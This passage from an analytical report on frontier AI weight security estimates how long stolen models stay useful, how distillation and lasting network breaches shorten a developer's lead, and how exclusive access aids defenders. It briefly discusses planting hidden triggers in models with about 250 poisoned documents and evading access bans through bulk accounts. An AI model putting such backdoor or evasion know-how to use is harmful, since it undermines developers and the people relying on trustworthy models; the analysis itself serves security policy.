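The value of security depends heavily on which lag is used. With the same guesses for *h* and *k*, CAISI's eight-month lag gives an *r* of nine months, so delaying a theft from the day the model is completed until three months later would remove a third of the rival's early access. With the 64-day lag between Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same delay would remove nearly all of it, and further delay would add almost nothing. The longer lag is probably more accurate for a state that wants a model for difficult, unfamiliar work, because it comes from harder tests that the rival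 had less chance to prepare for. The shorter lag may be about right for everyday programming.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

American officials believe distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a large part of why the lag is so short. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the models they say each Chinese company copied from. To get around American companies' ban on Chinese users, the Chinese companies allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and sent their questions through intermediaries known as "transfer stations". The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

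The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the claim is right, Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers and trained on them in little more than five weeks. A full training run takes about three months, so Moonshot must have used the answers in the last stages of training, when developers refine a model that is already largely built.

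Other details in the advisory are less convincing. It states that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in early 2025, before either existed. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models, or they may have merged several campaigns into one. Either way, the advisory is weak evidence about how much distillation contributed to R1, the model that first made Chinese companies look so close.

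The agencies say that distillation makes development "significantly shorter" but give no figure in months. *Keeping up with the GPTs* instead tries to estimate the saving in computing power, and describes its own evidence as patchy. Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. OpenAI's "mini" models, which the essay takes to be distilled from larger ones, are plausibly several times smaller and only slightly worse on many tests. The essay guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Rivals could plausibly collect enough data. About four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

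A saving in computing power can be converted, very roughly, into a saving in time. Epoch AI found that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. A company whose computing power grew at that rate would need about 14 months to triple it, so distillation that cut its needs to a third would save it up to 14 months. The real saving is almost certainly smaller, because training methods improve in the meantime, which also reduces the computing power a company needs, and because a model that learns to reason still has to do much of its training by trial and error. But even a few months would be a large saving compared with a lag of four to eight months.

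A developer that blocks distillation therefore makes its own weights more worth protecting, because a theft gives a rival more months of early access when *r* is longer. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Not selling access at all is more reliable. Rivals can't query a model that only its developer and a few partners can use, so keeping a model private for three months may lengthen *r* by more than three months.

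Restricting access to a model keeps rivals from learning from its answers, but this slows them only if developers of similar models do the same. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale the same month, and AISI had seen a similar jump in hacking ability in both. According to the advisory, Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. It launched GLM-5.3 in August. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 learned to hack from those answers, and OpenAI's safeguards should have blocked many of the relevant questions. Even so, Z.ai could learn from a model of roughly Mythos Preview's standard without access to Mythos Preview.

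## How does a stolen model lose its value?

A stolen model loses value when better models come out, when the thief builds or downloads something as good, or when the people the thief wanted to attack improve their defences. The weights themselves don't change, so the thief can still get the same work out of them years later. How fast the model loses value depends on what the thief wants it for.

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights have limited value if the next generation will soon surpass them. Nevo, the head of the team that wrote RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights, said that it depends on the use. He agreed that being surpassed by newer models matters for economic and strategic competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where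 it would otherwise be. He worried most about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee finds several possible motives for theft weak. If free open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, nobody should pay much for a stolen one. The weights also reveal little about how to build the next model. Banerjee takes two motives more seriously: removing the safeguards to misuse the model, and getting a model that isn't public yet.

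Nevo and Banerjee can both be right. A thief who wants to make money from a model, or to gain an edge over another country, needs it to be better than what others have, but one who wants to carry out an attack only needs it to be good enough for the job.

### The useful life of a one-off theft

A stolen model's useful life is the early access it gives, *r* − *d* months, whatever the thief uses it for. If *r* is 4 and *d* is 1, the useful life is three months. If better security delays the theft until month 3, it falls to one month.

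The advantage also shrinks during those months, because the thief's own models keep improving. Suppose both sides' models improve at METR's latest rate, doubling the length of tasks they can handle every 3.6 months. In month 1, the stolen model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the thief's own best model can. By month 3 it can handle tasks 1.2 times as long, and in month 4 the advantage is gone.

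The release cadence, *G*, does not appear in *r* − *d*. The developer's next model puts the developer ahead again, but it doesn't change how much better the stolen copy is than what the thief would otherwise have. This is why Nevo can say he doesn't care whether the company has something more capable a few months later.

The right value of *r* depends on the skill the thief wants and on who the thief is. A small group that relies on published weights could wait years if every developer that publishes weights leaves out the dangerous skill. Nevo's "years of advantage" is plausible for such a group, but not for a company a few months behind.

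The consequences of a theft can also last much longer than the stolen model's useful life. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers thought to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. Nevo cites an estimate that they had about 14 months of undetected access to the organisations they chose to spy on. The hackers didn't use a stolen AI model, but a thief who used one for a similar attack could keep that access long after the model had become ordinary.

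### What ends the value of each use

| Use | What ends its value | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access or copies | Customers can buy or download a model as good | Fast |
| Military and intelligence work | The state's own models can do the same work | Fast |
| Cyberattack | Defenders fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, or the attacker gets an equal model anyway | Fast for each weakness, slow for access already gained |
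| Biological misuse | The group could get an equally dangerous model without theft | Slow |
| Training the thief's own models | The thief's models match the stolen one | Fast, but the models trained with it remain |
| Speeding up AI research | The thief's own models speed up research as much | Fast, but the discoveries remain |

Selling access is probably the worst reason to steal a model. If the model is already on sale, the thief has to compete with its developer. Banerjee doubts a state such as Russia could match OpenAI's prices, because Russia has fewer chips and couldn't spread its costs over as many customers. A thief with an unreleased model would have something unique to sell, but Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing its own best model.

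The thief could instead sell copies of the weights to other governments, which Banerjee thinks might pay $100 million or more. With *r* at 4 and *d* at 1, a buyer would pay over $33 million for each month of advantage, even if the sale were instant. An activist might steal a model to publish it, which would leave nothing to sell and give every other rival the model on the same day.

Military and intelligence work doesn't require the best model in the world, so a government whose own companies are a few months behind can already do most of it. Just Security warns that capabilities Chinese companies gain by distillation can flow into military and intelligence systems, which would leave even less for a theft to add. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a better case for worrying about models that companies still use only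 internally, since a rival can't buy or distil those. Armed forces also usually take longer than three months to adopt new software, so much of a stolen model's useful life could pass before it reached anyone in the field.

They would also have reason to be careful with it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) notes that researchers have planted hidden triggers in models using as few as 250 documents. The Chinese government knows that a foreign model might carry such a trigger. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model so that it could recognise a stolen copy. An army can't easily rule out that an American company has planted something more harmful.

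Just knowing what a rival has is valuable to an intelligence service. When Lohn testified in April 2026, only selected partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, and he pointed out that China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. That motive for theft disappears once the developer sells access to the public.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. A weakness stops being useful when the system's owner fixes it, and defenders with a similar model can find and fix many of the same weaknesses. But three months is a long time for an attacker. Just Security reports that Mythos Preview may be able to turn a newly discovered weakness into a working attack within minutes or hours. Lohn adds that fixes often take a long time to reach vulnerable systems, because some machines are hard to shut down and updates occasionally crash computers. Attackers can study a fix to work out what it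 repairs, then attack whoever hasn't installed it. Even after the stolen model's useful life has ended, they may therefore still be able to use a weakness it found in its first week.

A thief might not even need the model, only a list of the security weaknesses it has found. Lohn says that AI companies hold lists of thousands that nobody has yet fixed. A list is much smaller than the weights, so limits on how fast data can leave a building would do little to protect it. It would also lose value faster than the model, since each fix makes an entry useless and the list can't be used to find new weaknesses.

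Nevo's point applies most clearly to biological misuse. A group that wants to make a biological weapon gains nothing from having a better model than everyone else, and may need the model's help only once. The value of the theft to that group depends on when it could get the same help without stealing a model. An open-weight model with the same general ability may not be enough, because its developer may have removed the dangerous knowledge.

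Eventually the group could afford to train a model itself. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, warns that this might happen shortly after frontier models become good enough to help novices. His best guess is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, though he would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold. Chips also give about 49% more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At these rates, a dangerous model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about 20 months, or in about three years if the computing power needed falls only threefold a year. A real group would probably take longer, because it would also need engineers and data.

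If *r* is 20 months, delaying a theft from month 1 to month 4 shortens the stolen model's useful life from 19 months to 16, or by about a sixth. If *r* is 4 months, the same delay leaves the model with no useful life. In the 20-month case, even a sixth may overstate the benefit, because a group that needs the model only once can do as much in 16 months as in 19. The delay mainly postpones the danger, which helps if somebody uses the extra time to prepare.

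A thief that trains its own models can use the stolen one as a teacher. This is distillation again, but the developer can't close the thief's accounts or limit the number of questions. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much computing power to train. Once the thief's own models match the stolen one, they can learn little more from it. A theft also adds less if the model is already on sale, because rivals can collect many of its answers anyway.

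The thief can also keep training the stolen model, which makes *r* − *d* an underestimate. Companies now get much of their progress from post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on a huge amount of text. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A rival that is good at post-training but short of chips could steal an expensive model and keep improving it for some time.

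Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is most worth stealing if it speeds up AI research. The stolen model would speed up the thief's research only until the thief's own models were as helpful, but the thief would keep whatever it had discovered by then.

### The cost of running a stolen model

All of these uses require the thief to run the model, which may be expensive. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this cost could make weights less worth stealing. A developer can improve results by spending more computing power on training, or by letting the finished model think for longer about each task. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the computing power the model uses to think.

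Ord's rule of thumb is that letting a model think 10 times as long improves its performance about as much as using 5 times as much computing power to train it. Thinking 100 times as long is therefore equivalent to about 25 times as much training. Ord imagines that training stops growing at roughly the level of GPT-4 and that all further progress comes from longer thinking. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says falls about fourfold a year. Starting from GPT-4's reported $78 million, the saving would be about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. Anyone who used the model as widely as its developer does would spend far more than that on running it.

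Epoch AI still estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, so a theft saves the thief more each year. Ord also considers the possibility that companies will have a model think for a long time and then train the next model on the results. The weights would then contain the benefit of that thinking, and a thief would get it without paying for it.

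But a thief still needs chips, and China has few of them. Its companies can rent chips abroad, but the United States is making that harder. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new American rules restrict Chinese access to overseas data centres as well as to advanced chips, and that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays. The rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that Huawei had no more of that chip to sell.

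China still has enough chips to run a stolen model for its own purposes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Horinger therefore has the equivalent of about 105,000. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them to hold its weights. If each copy needs 50 to run well, Horinger could run about 2,100 copies, each handling many requests at once. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, which is more power than any single AI data centre uses today.

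Running 2,100 copies would be plenty for a hacking unit or an intelligence agency, but not for a company that wanted to serve hundreds of millions of customers. If each task needed 100 times as much thinking, Horinger could do only a hundredth as many tasks, so Ord's argument matters a good deal for selling access and for using a stolen model throughout an economy. It also matters for AI research, where a thief would want to run many copies for weeks. While chips are running the stolen model, the thief can't use them to train its own.

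Chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, which lowers the thief's cost of running the stolen model by only about a tenth in three months. Over a longer period, the stolen model becomes expensive compared with newer ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better methods alone cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold a year. With better chips as well, the cost falls about 4.5-fold. The thief benefits from the better chips, but many of the better methods are built into new models, so after a year the stolen model could cost up to three times as much to run as a new one that does the same work.

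None of this protects against a thief with only a few important tasks. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of the 2024 estimate, 100 million tokens (roughly 75 million words) cost $500. At a hundred times that price they cost $50,000, which is trivial for a state and affordable for a well-funded criminal group. Longer thinking may even make such thefts more attractive. Ord warns that somebody could use enormous computing power on a few tasks and get results like those of a much more advanced model. A group that wants only one weapon design or one way into a power company's network can use a stolen model this way.

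### Stolen methods last longer

A thief that takes research methods instead of weights has to train a new model before it benefits, but it can reuse the methods in every later model until something better replaces them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) therefore consider some methods more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which made chatbots much more useful. A rival that had stolen this technique before publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

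The value of a head start in methods depends on how quickly methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated sixfold, or a halving about every four and a half months. Ho later guessed tenfold, or a halving every 3.6 months.

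MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster rate still, with the computing power needed to match an existing capability halving every two months. This measure is closer to a follower's situation than to the leader's.

These numbers are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate comes from three families of Meta's models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. As a rough guide, if a rival is six months behind in methods, stealing the current ones would let it get about 1.7 times as much out of its chips at the eight-month rate, and about 3.2 times as much at Ho's tenfold rate. Either would be a large gain for a Chinese company that can't buy enough chips.

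The thief probably wouldn't get all of the improvement. Ho thinks that much of it, perhaps most, comes from better training data, on which leading companies spend billions of dollars. Stealing a short description of how to make good data wouldn't give the thief the data itself. Many methods also work best at a large scale, so a company with a large data centre can make much better use of stolen methods than a small group can. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better methods cut the computing power needed for large models more than 3,000-fold, but possibly only 20-fold for very small ones. Most of the large gain came from two ideas that researchers had published openly.

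A stolen method also loses its value once the rival would have discovered it or read about it anyway, or once a better method replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. Rivals can work out some ideas by watching a finished product. Once OpenAI had released a model that visibly reasoned before answering, other developers knew that this was worth trying. A training trick that leaves no trace in the model's behaviour could stay secret for much longer.

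A thief who steals the weights doesn't usually get the methods too. Banerjee says the weights reveal little beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief could try asking the model about the methods. But an attacker who can reach the weights has probably already taken many of the methods, which are harder to protect. This reduces what a developer gains by protecting the weights alone. If stolen methods let a rival catch up in five months instead of eight, keeping the weights safe from that rival after month five achieves nothing.

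## Can short delays add up to a lasting lead?

A developer can stay ahead even if thieves eventually steal every model it makes, as long as it keeps finishing better ones. Each theft then gives the thief only what the developer had some months earlier. The size of the lead depends on how long the theft is delayed relative to the time between releases, and on whether the thief has to break in again for each new model.

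### The rolling lead

Suppose a developer completes a new model every *G* months, and an attacker obtains each one *d* months later. The table sets *G* to six and starts on the day the developer completes model 3.

| Months | Developer's best model | Thief's best, *d* = 3 | Thief's best, *d* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3–6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6–9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9–12 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 12–15 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
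| 15–18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With a three-month delay, the thief is one generation behind half the time and level the other half, an average of half a generation behind. With a nine-month delay, it alternates between one and two generations behind, an average of 1.5.

Both averages equal *d*/*G* for any delay *d* and any interval *G* between models. Only the developer has each model for its first *d* months, and a new model arrives every *G* months, so on average the developer has *d*/*G* models that the thief doesn't. At the 2026 pace of one model every four or five months, a three-month delay keeps the thief 0.6 to 0.75 generations behind on average.

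The lead in months is *d*, because the thief reaches every level of capability *d* months after the developer. Successive delays don't add up, so if a developer delays ten thefts by three months each, the thief ends up three months behind, not thirty. The total time the developer spends ahead does grow, and with three-month delays it is twelve months out of every 24.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, includes a delay in its definition of security levels. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months. If a company that only just met this standard produced a new model every four months, it could count on being a generation ahead about half the time. Sooner or later, though, a model would be stolen within two months. If the chances are independent, the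 probability that five models in a row would all go unstolen for two months is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

### The effective lead

A rival that also trains its own models is never more than *r* months behind, however good the developer's security is. The developer's effective lead is therefore the smaller of *d* and *r*. If *r* is 4, raising *d* from 1 to 3 gains the developer two months, but raising it from 4 to 8 gains nothing. With a new generation every four months, the developer can't stay more than one generation ahead on average.

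Since nobody knows *r* exactly, it makes sense to aim for a delay somewhat longer than the best estimate. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months in June 2026. In the same article, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says China may well have very good models it has kept private.

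The developer's own security also affects *r*, because a rival that steals research methods catches up sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company that judges its weights to be in more danger than its methods might reasonably protect the weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and the methods only at the second. If a rival wants both, much of the extra effort spent on the weights could be wasted.

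### What breaks the calculation

The simple version assumes that stolen models don't help the rival's own research. Suppose *d* is 6 and *r* starts at 8, but each stolen model helps the rival enough to shorten *r* by a month per generation. The lead stays at six months for three generations, because theft is still at least as quick as the rival's own work. It then falls to five months and then to four, even though the developer's security hasn't weakened. A longer delay would help only indirectly, by making each stolen model less useful to the rival's researchers when it arrived.

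Generations also differ in how much they improve on the previous one. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 Pro scored eight points higher than OpenAI's previous generation, and GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than the generation before it. A thief who was one generation behind would have been twice as far behind in the first case, though *d*/*G* doesn't reflect this difference. A month of delay is worth most when the new model is a large improvement.

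A thief short of chips catches up in what its best model can do, but not in how much work it can do with that model. The time the thief needs to get the model running also adds to *d*.

Finally, the delay has to hold for every model. In the nine-month case in the table, the thief would get model 5 in month 21. If it gets that model in month 13 instead, it skips from model 3 to model 5, and protecting model 4 no longer matters. The thief then has the same model as the developer until the developer completes model 6 in month 18. By month 21 the lead is back to what it would have been without the lapse. A single lapse therefore does temporary damage, provided that the attacker doesn't keep access to the developer's systems.

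### One theft or a lasting breach

The delay before a theft is the time the attacker needs to break in plus the time it needs to copy the weights. An attacker that keeps its access after the first theft doesn't have to break in again, so only the copying time delays the theft of each later model. Copying may take hours or days, or about 23 days if transfers are limited to one megabyte per second. A developer that delayed the first theft by six months could therefore have its next three models stolen after less than a month each.

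An intruder who stays can also read about new research methods as the staff develop them, which shortens *r*. They could even copy a model shortly before training ends.

The next table gives the developer's average lead over 24 months against a rival that would be eight months behind without any theft. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that progress is smooth and copying takes no time. The lead is zero while the intruders have access. After they lose access, it grows by one month each month until it returns to eight months.

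| What happens | Average lead in months |
|---|---|
| No theft | 8.0 |
| One-off theft in month 3 | 6.7 |
| Break-in in month 3, intruders stay | 1.0 |
| Break-in in month 6, intruders stay | 2.0 |
| Break-in in month 3, eviction after 4 months each time, return 3 months later | 1.6 |
| Break-in in month 3, eviction after 4 months each time, return 6 months later | 2.5 |
| Break-in in month 3, eviction after 4 months, no return | 5.3 |

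A one-off theft shortens the developer's average lead by 1.3 months, and a breach that starts on the same day and never ends shortens it by seven. Delaying the lasting breach by three months recovers only one of those seven months. Evicting the intruders after four months recovers 4.3 months if they never come back, 1.5 if they need six months to return, and only 0.6 if they return within three. So detection helps more than a longer first delay if the developer also makes the next break-in harder. This condition matters less over a longer period, because the first delay happens only once. Over four years, the developer's average lead is slightly larger even when evicted intruders return within three months (1.1 months) than when intruders break in three months later and stay (1.0).

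If an attacker breaks in every six months, takes the newest model and loses access, the developer's lead falls to zero at each theft and grows to six months before the next. The average lead is therefore three months, half the time between thefts.

It is uncertain whether attackers would get many chances to steal a model. Banerjee suggests that they might have only one, because AI companies would tighten security after a theft, but adds that many chances wouldn't be surprising, since security is hard. In Dean's scenario, China steals an American company's best model in early 2027, the US government finds out within a month, and the company strengthens its defences, which keeps the theft close to a one-off. But a company that doesn't notice a theft has no particular reason to strengthen its defences.

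### How long intruders stay

The SolarWinds attack, which reached its victims through the company's software updates, is a well-documented example of a lasting breach. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, dates the start of the campaign to September 2019 in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The security firm FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, which gives the usual figure of about 14 months from start to detection. But GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that, according to SolarWinds' chief executive, the attackers were inside as early as January 2019, which would make the gap 22 months.

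Customers were exposed for less time. The attackers first tested whether they could insert code into SolarWinds' software and began adding the real backdoor only in February 2020, so they had about nine months at most to use it against customers before FireEye noticed. To hide the attack, they removed the malicious code from SolarWinds' own systems in June 2020, according to the company, and nobody had detected them by then.

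If a developer completes a new generation every four months, an intruder would see about two completed in nine months and three in 14. An intruder who had stayed inside Anthropic for the 14 months from September 2025 could have taken Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.

The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) criticizes the government for still removing the intruders from agencies' networks six months after the discovery. GAO couldn't rule out that the intruders had kept some hidden access even after that. Some agencies had kept records of network activity for only 90 or 180 days, and others had kept none, so they couldn't reconstruct what the intruders had done.

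Attackers can also keep their access after the weakness that let them in is fixed. The White House attributed a separate attack on Microsoft Exchange email servers to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The intruders installed small programs that gave them remote control, and GAO notes that these let them carry on after the servers' owners had installed the fix.

A more recent campaign is closer to what an AI company might face. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins at American technology companies, law firms and others by hackers with suspected links to China. The hackers put a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. They went undetected for an average of 393 days, and in multiple cases downloaded companies' internal code. They typically kept two or more compromised devices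 as backups. At one victim, they installed a new backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months ahead. An AI developer in that position might believe it had removed the intruders, train its next model and have that one stolen too.

Most breaches end sooner. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before detection was 14 days for all the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. The four months in the table of average leads is based on the espionage figure. That figure covers only breaches that somebody eventually found, so the true median for spies may be longer. But a frontier developer probably watches the machines that hold its weights more closely than most companies watch their routers.

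### Evicting intruders nobody has seen

A developer that can't tell whether it has intruders can still evict them on a schedule, for example by changing all its keys and rebuilding its machines from clean copies. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this kind of contest as a game in which the attacker and the defender can each seize control of a system by making a move. Each move uses resources, and neither player knows who is in control until it moves. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the model to resetting passwords, replacing encryption keys and refreshing virtual machines. *Flip the Cloud* (2015) points out that if the defender never moves, a single move gives the attacker control for good.

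Regular resets change this a great deal. Suppose an attacker breaks in once every six months, and the developer resets everything once a month. Each month there is a one-in-six chance of a break-in, which on average comes halfway through the month, so the attacker is in control for a twelfth of the time. In general, if the attacker breaks in less often than the developer resets, the attacker's share of the time is the break-in rate divided by twice the reset rate, a result that *BG-FlipIn* (2025) restates.

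Model weights don't fit the game perfectly, because regaining control of a machine doesn't recover a copy the attacker has already taken. A reset helps only if it comes before the copying is finished, which it usually won't on a fast connection. With the one-megabyte limit, though, the attacker needs 23 days and gets an average of 15 before the next reset. The attacker would usually have to break in again six months later, and by then the developer would have a newer model. Resets and limits on outgoing data may therefore achieve much more together than either does alone.

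The game also assumes that a defender's move always works. According to Kutscher, backdoors such as BRICKSTORM routinely survive standard clean-ups and restarts, so a real developer would probably do worse than the formula suggests.

### Faster releases

If the thief's delay, *d*, stays at six months but the developer produces a new generation every three months instead of every six, the thief goes from one generation behind to two. If each generation is still as big an improvement as before, the developer's six-month lead now covers twice as much progress. But if the developer has only split the same progress into smaller steps, the thief is no further behind than before.

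Completing models more often may also make it harder to keep *d* at six months. In two years, a developer completes four models at the slower pace and eight at the faster one. If each model has an independent 95% chance of lasting two months without being stolen, the chance that all of them do is 81% for four models and 66% for eight. In practice the chances aren't independent, because models share data centres and staff. One breach could expose several models, and one security improvement could protect them all.

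The developer also has more models to protect at the same time. Each needs protection against a given rival until month *r*, so about *r*/*G* models need it at once. If *r* is 8, that means two models at a four-month cadence and four at a two-month cadence.

Faster training doesn't necessarily make better defences faster to build. Dean estimates that moving from the third security level to the fifth would take about 12 months, even as a top government priority and with help from highly capable AI. If the developer completed a new generation of models every four months, it would finish three more before the new defences were ready.

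More frequent releases also mean that a thief gets a newer model. If an attacker breaks in at a random time, the newest model will have existed, on average, for half the time between releases. That is three months if a new generation arrives every six months, and one month if it arrives every two. An attacker who can choose when to break in will get an even newer model.

### When the lead stops rolling

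A rolling lead depends on the developer completing new models. If it completes none, the rival catches up after *d* or *r* months, whichever is fewer, and stays level. OpenAI took 18 months to get clearly past GPT-4. With gaps that long and a three-month delay, a thief would be level with the developer for 15 of every 18 months.

Even a short pause in development can lengthen the time a thief spends level with the developer. With a new generation every four months and a three-month delay, the thief is normally level for one month in each cycle. If the developer starts training its next model six weeks late, as Anthropic plans to do, and therefore finishes six weeks late, the thief is level for two and a half months. With a six-month delay and an *r* of at least six, the thief wouldn't draw level even with the pause, because the new model would arrive two weeks before the thief got the old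 one.

The 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, from Situational Awareness, calls a healthy lead a necessary buffer. A developer eight months ahead of a rival's own work could pause for six months and still be two months ahead. But if thieves take its best model early in the pause, the rival can start from that model and overtake the developer before the pause ends. A developer that plans to use its lead for a pause therefore needs to delay theft for at least as long as the pause lasts.

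During an agreed pause, both sides stop training, so the rival can close the gap only by theft. Every extra month of delay then counts, even beyond the usual *r*.

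## What can defenders do with a few months of exclusive access?

A developer that is months ahead can use the time to strengthen other people's defences. While only the developer and its chosen partners have a capability, they can harden systems by looking for the weaknesses it exposes and fixing them before attackers have it too. This period of exclusive access lasts until somebody else builds or steals the capability, so protecting the weights can extend the window. The value of the extra time depends on how much hardening defenders can finish in it.

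### Why a lead gives time to prepare

Dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at a few rich companies and then spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford any given level of capability (the "access effect"), and the biggest spenders can reach a higher level than before (the "performance effect"). In the paper's example, a large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability, a medium-sized company follows, and by the time an individual can afford to do the same, the large company has a much better model.

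Pilz and colleagues define the critical period as the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its arrival in malicious hands. During this period, the leader can use its better model for defence, for example to find flaws in software before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. This advantage shrinks as everybody's models get close to finding every flaw in a program. The leader can still run more copies at that point, but a better model no longer helps much. A theft shortens the critical period because the thief doesn't have to wait for costs to fall.

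In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls a similar idea an "adaptation buffer", the limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. She argues that trying to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for ever would fail. Helping a novice to attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, and any fixed level keeps getting cheaper to reach. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and machines.

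Toner's buffer can start before the dangerous model exists, as soon as somebody can clearly forecast what it will do. Society can therefore lengthen the buffer by forecasting earlier and by delaying the spread. Better security for weights helps only with the delay. Preparation that defenders did before the model existed is still useful if the model is later stolen.

She warns that the buffer may be too short or the defences too hard to build, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to put more effort into adaptation, alongside restricting what models can do. Neither work measures how much adaptation is possible in a few months. Since April 2026 there has been a large practical test.

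### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but decided not to sell it to the public. The company said that models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that this one had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access for defensive work. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would provide up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

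About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. The model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that would have let someone run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

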